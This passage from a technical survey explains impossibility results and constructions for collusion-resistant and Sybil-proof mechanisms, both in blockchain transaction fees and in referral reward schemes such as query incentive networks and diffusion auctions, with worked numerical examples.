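Chung and Shi prove that when block space is limited, no mechanism that ever confirms a transaction can be both truthful for users and 1-SCP. The result covers lotteries, and it doesn't require the mechanism to be truthful for the producer.

Part of the problem arises even with a single user. Suppose the user must bid at least 4 dollars to get into a block and then pays 4, of which the producer keeps 1. A user who values inclusion at 3.50 could bid 4 and get 75 cents back from the producer, and each would gain 25 cents. The protocol can prevent this by burning the whole price.

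But a producer that earns nothing from fees also loses nothing by replacing one user with another. When a block is full, anyone left out who values a place at more than the price can pay the producer for one. Charging users their full values would remove this opportunity, but it would also give them a reason to bid less.

The proof depends on limited block space. If every user willing to pay the posted price fits into the block, nobody needs to buy someone else's place, and burning the revenue from that price makes the mechanism resistant to collusion between the producer and any number of users.

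Chung and Shi also relax the assumption that fake bids are free unless the current block confirms them. In Bitcoin, users cannot withdraw a transaction after broadcasting it, so a later block may confirm a fake bid and charge for it. Chung and Shi therefore charge cheaters a fraction $\gamma$ of the worst possible cost, which is the difference between the bid and the transaction's true value.

Even with this charge, the producer can profit from a fake bid under the second-price rule. In the example, a fake bid of 7.99 would cost the producer at most 7.99 dollars and bring in 9.98. Chung and Shi's burning second-price auction, however, has all three properties for any $\gamma$ above 0 and any coalition size $c$. It confirms a random selection of the eligible transactions, confirming fewer as $\gamma$ approaches 0.

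Randomness is necessary here because, even at the highest charge, no deterministic mechanism that ever confirms two transactions in one block can be both truthful for users and resistant to collusion between a producer and two users. The approach also works less well on blockchains such as Ethereum, where a transaction may be able to specify that it is valid only for a certain block.

### Protecting only the joint surplus

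Roughgarden had conjectured that no mechanism always satisfies his three properties. Chung and colleagues confirm this for mechanisms in which users are supposed to bid their true values, including those that use lotteries. They first prove a simpler result, which requires honest bidding to maximise the joint surplus. Without lotteries, the proof is short:

1. The mechanism must confirm the highest bids. If it confirmed a lower bid instead of a higher one, those two users could swap bids and raise the joint surplus.
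2. The amount it burns can depend only on how many transactions it confirms. Otherwise, the group could use fake bids to recreate a block that burned less.
3. Because space is limited, there is a largest number of transactions that the mechanism ever confirms. Suppose it is two. Whenever at least two users have high enough values, the mechanism must confirm two, or the group could gain by recreating a block that does.
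4. Suppose three users have values of 100, 90 and 60, and these are high enough. To be truthful, the mechanism must charge the first two 60 each, because either could have got in with any bid above 60.
5. The producer can now add a fake bid of 80. Both users pay 80, the amount burned stays the same, and the producer gains 40.

Step 3 uses the assumption that block space is limited, and step 5 uses the requirement that the mechanism be truthful for the producer. Dropping that requirement allows the second-price rule, which has the other two properties. The ban on lotteries only shortens the proof.

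The result for OCA-proofness also depends on asking users for their true values. Chung and colleagues construct a mechanism, which they call contrived, that has all three properties without requiring users to report their true values. It works because users can follow one bidding rule for their own benefit and another for the group's.

A simpler mechanism works if users can coordinate their bids. It charges a posted price, fills the block at random from the users who accept it, and burns the payments. In the example with a base fee of 1 dollar, the fourth user could agree to bid nothing, leaving the block to the three most valuable transactions. This would maximize the group's joint surplus while the producer still followed the rules.

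In this model, a user cannot improve its chances in such a lottery by submitting extra bids, because only one bid can carry the user's real transaction. The single-item lottery that Pan and colleagues ruled out was vulnerable because a bidder could win the item under any of its names.

### Blocks with one slot

Gafni and Yaish describe exactly which rules without lotteries are OCA-proof when a block has room for one transaction. Such a rule must give the slot to the highest bidder, provided that this bidder's value exceeds a fixed amount that the protocol burns. The designer can still choose how much the winner pays the producer on top of the burn.

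If the rule is also truthful for users, it must be a second-price auction with a burned minimum price. If it is instead truthful for the producer, the winner's payment can depend only on the winning bid, because the producer could otherwise raise the payment with fake bids. For example, if the burned amount is 2 dollars and the two highest values are 10 and 8 dollars, truthfulness for users requires a payment of 8 dollars, and a lower one if the second value were lower. That payment depends on a losing bid, so the rule can be truthful for both users and the producer only if it never sells the slot.

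For lotteries, Gafni and Yaish proved only that a rule with all three properties could guarantee at most 84.2 per cent of the possible joint surplus and could never include a lone bid with a probability above 91.4 per cent. They left open whether such a lottery existed. Chung and colleagues' theorem rules it out if users are supposed to bid their true values.

Relaxing the requirement that truthful bidding be a dominant strategy helps more. If users' values are drawn independently from a known distribution, a designer can require only that truthful bidding be best on average when the others bid truthfully. Gafni and Yaish cite a mechanism from their earlier work that meets this requirement and is also OCA-proof and truthful for the producer, and one by other researchers that is side-contract-proof. Users who can see each other's bids before bidding may still gain by lying.

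### Colluders who do not trust each other

The definitions so far assume that colluders know each other's values. *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices* (2024) objects that this describes collusion between parties who trust each other. The paper counts an agreement as collusion only if every member has a reason to be honest when making it and expects to benefit.

This makes private refunds less attractive. Suppose one user has a value that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 dollars, and the producer receives a posted price of 4. If the producer offers to return 2 dollars to users who value the space at less than the price, everyone will claim the refund, so the producer's average revenue will fall from 2.40 dollars to 1.60. But at a posted price of 8, the producer would gain by offering a discount. The paper finds that with a single bidder, the mechanisms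 that are truthful and resist this kind of collusion are exactly the posted prices that are not too high.

### Threats and harm to others

A producer can also use its control over the block to demand money. Suppose the base fee is 4 dollars and the producer announces that it will leave out anyone who does not pay it 3 dollars directly. The users with values of 10 and 8 are still better off paying, and the producer collects 6 dollars. The threat is believable because the producer earns almost nothing from including users who refuse. The joint surplus is still 10 dollars, so OCA-proofness does not rule out such threats.

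Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg (2024), in *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, call a mechanism off-chain influence-proof if the producer cannot profit in this way. Ethereum's rule lacks this property even with unlimited block space. They find a second-price auction that achieves it using cryptography, but prove that the property is incompatible with strong forms of collusion resistance. *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2025) describes all the mechanisms with this property and finds some that don't need the cryptography.

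Zhang, Park and Wu (2026), in *Beyond Incentive Compatibility*, accept that some coalitions will profit and try to protect everyone else. They require that participants cannot hurt honest participants without also hurting themselves. Truthfulness does not guarantee this. In the second-price example, the third user could raise its bid from 3 dollars to 7 at no cost to itself, and the two winners would each pay 4 dollars more.

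Zhang and colleagues prove that when a single producer controls a block with limited space, a mechanism can have any three of these four properties, but not all four: it is truthful for users, it is truthful for the producer, it prevents a coalition of the producer and one user from harming others at no loss to itself, and it sometimes pays the producer. The conflict arises mainly because the producer can leave out honest bids without losing money.

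A committee of at least three producers can achieve all four if fewer than half of its members collude. The committee charges a posted price, fills the block with transactions from randomly chosen users who accept that price, and shares a fixed sum if the block confirms any transaction. Zhang and colleagues argue that this requires only a reliable way to record every bid and a source of randomness that nobody can influence. Randomness is necessary because any deterministic mechanism that is truthful for users and stops them from harming each other without any loss to themselves must confirm nothing when there are more bids than slots.

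Some coalitions can still profit. Suppose the price is 4 dollars, a committee of five shares 4 dollars per block, and no honest user will pay the price. Two committee members can persuade a user who values inclusion at 3 dollars to bid 4. The user loses 1 dollar and the two members receive 1.60, so together the three gain 60 cents. The other members also receive their shares, and no honest user loses a place. If an honest transaction were already going through, the committee would receive its 4 dollars anyway, so the three could not gain this way.

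## Referral rewards, where the two protections conflict

Bitcoin's proportional rule withstands both splitting and merging, but people who pass on a message have no hash rate to divide among their names. If a sponsor rewards everyone in the chain that carried a question to someone who could answer it, any of them can add an invented name to try to collect more. A rule that makes this unprofitable can instead encourage neighbours in the chain to pose as one person. A rule that prevents both pays nothing to anyone in the middle of the chain.

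### Rewards that halve along the chain

In 2009, the US defence research agency DARPA challenged teams to find ten red balloons around the country. *On Bitcoin and Red Balloons* (Babaioff, Dobzinski and colleagues, 2011) describes how the winning team, from MIT, offered 2,000 dollars to whoever found a balloon, 1,000 to the person who had recruited the finder, 500 to that person's recruiter, and so on. A finder could recruit a fake identity, report the balloon under the fake name and collect 3,000 dollars instead of 2,000.

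In a smaller example, the person who answers a question gets 8 dollars and each predecessor gets half of their successor's reward. Ann passes the question to Bob, who answers it, so Ann gets 4 dollars and Bob gets 8. If Bob inserts a fake predecessor between Ann and himself, he collects 8 + 4 = 12 dollars, while Ann's reward falls to 2. Each further fake earns him half as much as the one before, so his total approaches 16 dollars and Ann's approaches zero.

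The same rule does resist collusion. If Bob gave Ann the answer and she submitted it as her own, they would have 8 dollars to share instead of 12.

### Why the middle person gets nothing

*Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2020) derives the conflict for rules that reward only the people on the chain leading to the chosen answer. In a chain of $n$ people, the last of whom has the answer, the $j$-th person receives $x(j,n)$. This reward depends only on $j$ and $n$ and is never negative. Passing the question on costs nothing, and a coalition tries to maximize its members' total reward.

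Sybil-proofness requires that a person who adds one name does not gain:

$$x(j,n) \geq x(j,n+1) + x(j+1,n+1).$$

Applying this condition repeatedly rules out any number of extra names. Collusion-proofness requires that $m+1$ neighbours do not gain by posing as one:

$$x(j,n) \leq \sum_{k=0}^{m} x(j+k,n+m).$$

Chains of one, two and three people are enough to show the conflict:

1. A lone answerer could pose as a chain of two. To prevent this, $x(1,1) \geq x(1,2) + x(2,2)$.
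2. In a chain of two, either person could add a name. To prevent this, $x(1,2) \geq x(1,3) + x(2,3)$ and $x(2,2) \geq x(2,3) + x(3,3)$.
3. Substituting step 2 into step 1 gives $x(1,1) \geq x(1,3) + 2x(2,3) + x(3,3)$. The middle reward appears twice because either person in the chain of two could claim it with an extra name.
4. Three real people could pose as a lone answerer. To prevent this, $x(1,1) \leq x(1,3) + x(2,3) + x(3,3)$.
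5. Steps 3 and 4 can both hold only if $x(2,3) \leq 0$. Since rewards are never negative, the middle person gets exactly zero.

The same argument applies to any three neighbours in a longer chain, so everyone between the first person and the answerer gets nothing. Zhang and colleagues prove that the only rules with both properties pay a fixed amount to the first person and a fixed amount to the answerer. Someone who is both gets both amounts. If the payments are 4 and 8 dollars, for example, a lone answerer gets 12 dollars and can't earn more by using extra names.

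In this model, passing the question on takes no effort, so a middle person loses nothing by doing it. If it took any effort, they would do better to ignore the question.

*Mechanism Design for Time Critical and Cost Critical Task Execution via Crowdsourcing* (Nath, Dayama and colleagues, 2012) had already proved that no mechanism could meet its full list of desirable properties, and turned to approximate versions. *Sybil-proof Mechanisms in Query Incentive Networks* (2013) instead requires only that fake names be unprofitable on average, which it achieves by giving most of the reward to the answerer and the person who referred them directly. However, someone who knows more about the network may still gain from a fake name, and groups can gain by colluding.

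### Protection against pairs

A rule can reward everyone and still be Sybil-proof if it has to resist only coalitions of two. Zhang and colleagues' double geometric mechanism does this with the formula

$$x(j,n) = (1-\alpha)^{j-1}\alpha^{n-j}\delta.$$

If $\alpha$ is 1/3 and $\delta$ is 27 dollars, each person gets half of their successor's reward, as in the first example, but the answerer's reward now shrinks as the chain grows.

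| People in the chain | Rewards, from first person to answerer (dollars) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 27 |
| 2 | 9, 18 | 27 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 12 | 21 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 15 |

In a chain of two, Bob gets 18 dollars. If he adds a fake predecessor, he still gets 6 + 12 = 18. Two neighbours who pose as one also break even. But three people who would get 21 dollars between them can pose as a lone answerer and collect 27. The proportional gain grows with the size of the group, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it has no upper limit. Long chains also pay very little. Ten people would share about 1.40 dollars.

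In *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks*, Tang and Zhang (2023) confirm that no rule for chains of three or more people can be Sybil-proof and collusion-proof while paying everyone. Their first mechanism fixes the ratio between neighbours' rewards and lets the designer choose how the answerer's reward depends on the length of the chain. If the ratio is one half, Sybil-proofness requires the answerer's reward to fall by at least a third with each additional person, while collusion-proofness requires its total fall to stay below half, however many people join. These requirements conflict once two people are added, because two successive falls of a third reduce the reward by more than half.

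Tang and Zhang also state that the Sybil-proof version resists collusion by pairs, but this is true only if the reward falls by exactly a third. If the reward fell from 27 dollars to 13.50 when a second person joined, the two would get 20.25 between them and could gain by posing as one person.

Their second mechanism allows small gains from both attacks. Adding one fake name is profitable whatever fraction of their successor's reward the designer gives each person. When that fraction is one half, its formula implies that one fake name raises a person's reward by about 10 per cent, while two lower it by 6 per cent. At that fraction, pairs lose by posing as one person, but groups of three gain about 7 per cent, compared with 29 per cent under the double geometric mechanism.

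### Spreading Bitcoin transactions

A miner who passes on a transaction creates competitors for its fee, whereas someone who cannot answer a question loses nothing by passing it on. Babaioff and colleagues therefore propose paying the computers that pass a transaction along, called relays. Each relay signs the transaction and names the next recipient, so later recipients cannot remove earlier names.

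If the ordinary fee is 1 and the miner who confirms the transaction is the $h$-th name in the chain, that miner gets $1 + \beta(H-h+1)$ and every earlier name gets $\beta$. Nobody gets anything if the chain has more than $H$ names. The miner gains nothing by adding names before claiming the fee, because the formula already pays the miner as much as they would collect in total by extending the chain to $H$ names.

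A relay, by contrast, would get $2\beta$ instead of $\beta$ if it added a fake name to a chain that went on to win. But the fake name uses up one of the $H$ places, which deters the relay from adding it. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, $H$ is 5, and everyone passes the transaction to three others. The first relay has 120 recipients below it who could win. If it adds a fake name before passing the transaction on, only 39 of them remain within the limit, so it exchanges 120 chances of earning 1 for 39 chances of earning 2.

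This works only if enough other miners know about the transaction. Otherwise, the relay would do better to cut off recipients to increase its own chance of winning. With $\beta = 1$, at least 15 relays must receive the transaction at the start. A hybrid of two such schemes keeps the average total payment to at most three times the ordinary fee.

The resulting protection is weaker than a dominant strategy would give. Babaioff and colleagues repeatedly eliminate strategies that are worse than some alternative against every remaining combination of the others' strategies. Passing the transaction on without adding names survives every order of elimination, and in one order it is the only strategy left. The proof assumes that miners have equal computing power and that the network consists of regular trees.

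Babaioff and colleagues also prove that no Sybil-proof scheme can make this behaviour a dominant strategy when the trees have three or more levels. The difficulty again comes from the middle person in a chain, this time without collusion. Suppose the recipients of a transaction always add just enough names to make the winning chain three names long. The first relay can then claim the middle place with a fake name without lengthening the chain, so a Sybil-proof scheme must pay nothing for that place. But a real relay there needs a positive reward, because passing the transaction on creates competition.

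The scheme does not protect against coalitions either. A miner just beyond the limit can work under the name of the relay before it, which raises the pair's chance of winning.

*Maximal Information Propagation via Lotteries* (2021) instead lets each relay decide how much of the reward to keep. A relay that wants more can keep more, so it doesn't need fake names.

### Sharing a fixed budget

In *Sybil-Proof Mechanism for Information Propagation with Budgets* (Zheng, Ge and colleagues, 2024), a sponsor wants people to do some work, such as labelling pictures, and to recruit others. Each participant can do only a limited amount of work and must divide it among the names they use, much as miners divide hash rate.

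The mechanism sorts participants into layers by their distance from the sponsor. Each layer receives part of the remaining budget according to its work, and participants beyond the first layer then give a fraction $\beta$ of their share to their recruiters. In one example, the budget is 100, $\beta$ is 0.2 and eight people do equal amounts of work. The three in the first layer start with 20 each, the next three with 5 each and the last two with 2.5each. After the transfers, a first-layer participant who was the only recruiter of two people has 22. The eight receive 80 in total, which leaves 20 for further recruits.

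Participants gain nothing by dividing their work among names that share the same recruiters. But Zheng and colleagues prove only that a participant who also poses as their own recruits receives a total of at most $1/(1-\beta)$ times the honest reward, or 1.25 times in this example. The bound requires each participant's capacity to be small compared with the work in their own layer and those above it. In the example, the first six participants are too large for the guarantee to apply, although the first would lose by creating a fake recruit.

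Zheng and colleagues also show why they need a limit on work. Without one, the sponsor cannot distinguish a real recruit from a fake one, so if recruiting never lowers a person's reward and faking a recruit never raises their total reward, the recruit must get nothing and the recruiter must gain nothing. They leave collusion for future work.

### Auctions that spread by invitation

In a diffusion auction, the seller knows only a few buyers, who can invite others, who can in turn invite more. Buyers who invite others bring in competitors, so the auction has to reward invitations. *Sybil-Proof Diffusion Auction in Social Networks* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one buyer's invitations raise the highest value from 30 to 90. The VCG auction pays that buyer the difference of 60, and would pay another 60 to a fake identity placed next to the buyer in the chain. The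 information diffusion mechanism, a rule that prevents the seller from losing money, lets the buyer acquire the item for 30 and resell it for 50. By adding a fake bid of 89, the buyer can raise the resale price to 89.

A participant can make a real rival look suspicious by not inviting them, so excluding every suspicious buyer does not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues instead set an inviter's resale price using only bids from buyers who cannot be that inviter's fakes. For example, a buyer whom the seller can reach along two separate paths cannot be a fake, since every path to a fake passes through its owner. This rule is Sybil-proof, but unless the seller has an outside list of trusted identities, everyone except the winner gets nothing. A second version rewards some inviters by crediting them with particular buyers. In one example, two inviters earn 2 and 5, and the seller's revenue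 falls from 29 to 22.

Chen and colleagues prove that deterministic Sybil-proof rules that never cost the seller money and never make truthful buyers worse off can, in the worst case, sell the item to a buyer who values it at an arbitrarily small fraction of the highest value. For any such rule, another earns vastly more revenue in some network. In simulated networks of 100 buyers, however, both of their rules usually sold the item to someone who valued it nearly as much as the highest-value buyer, especially when buyers had many connections.

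*Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that few diffusion auctions are Sybil-proof and "virtually none offer collusion resistance". Of the eight earlier mechanisms it compares, three are Sybil-proof and none is collusion-proof. The paper's own mechanism chooses the winner at random, which avoids the worst case for deterministic rules. If values lie between 0 and 1 and the highest is $v$, the winner's value averages at least $v^2/2$, which is a weak guarantee when $v$ is small.

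Suppose four buyers in a chain value an item at 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Under the new mechanism, they win with probabilities of 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.6, so the winner's value averages 0.72. The information diffusion mechanism would give the item to the first buyer, who values it at 0.2. But under the new mechanism, only the first buyer earns anything from referrals, so the third gets nothing for inviting the fourth.

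A modified version is also collusion-proof but earns the seller less revenue. Zhang and colleagues assume, however, that a coalition's members are connected in the network and all value the item equally. If their values differ, even two buyers can gain by colluding. Suppose the first values the item at 0.2 and invites a second who values it at 0.8. If both bid truthfully, they gain 0.38 and 0.18 on average. If they agree to bid 0 and 1 instead, the second buyer always wins and pays the first 0.5, so they gain 0.5 and 0.3 without any side payment.
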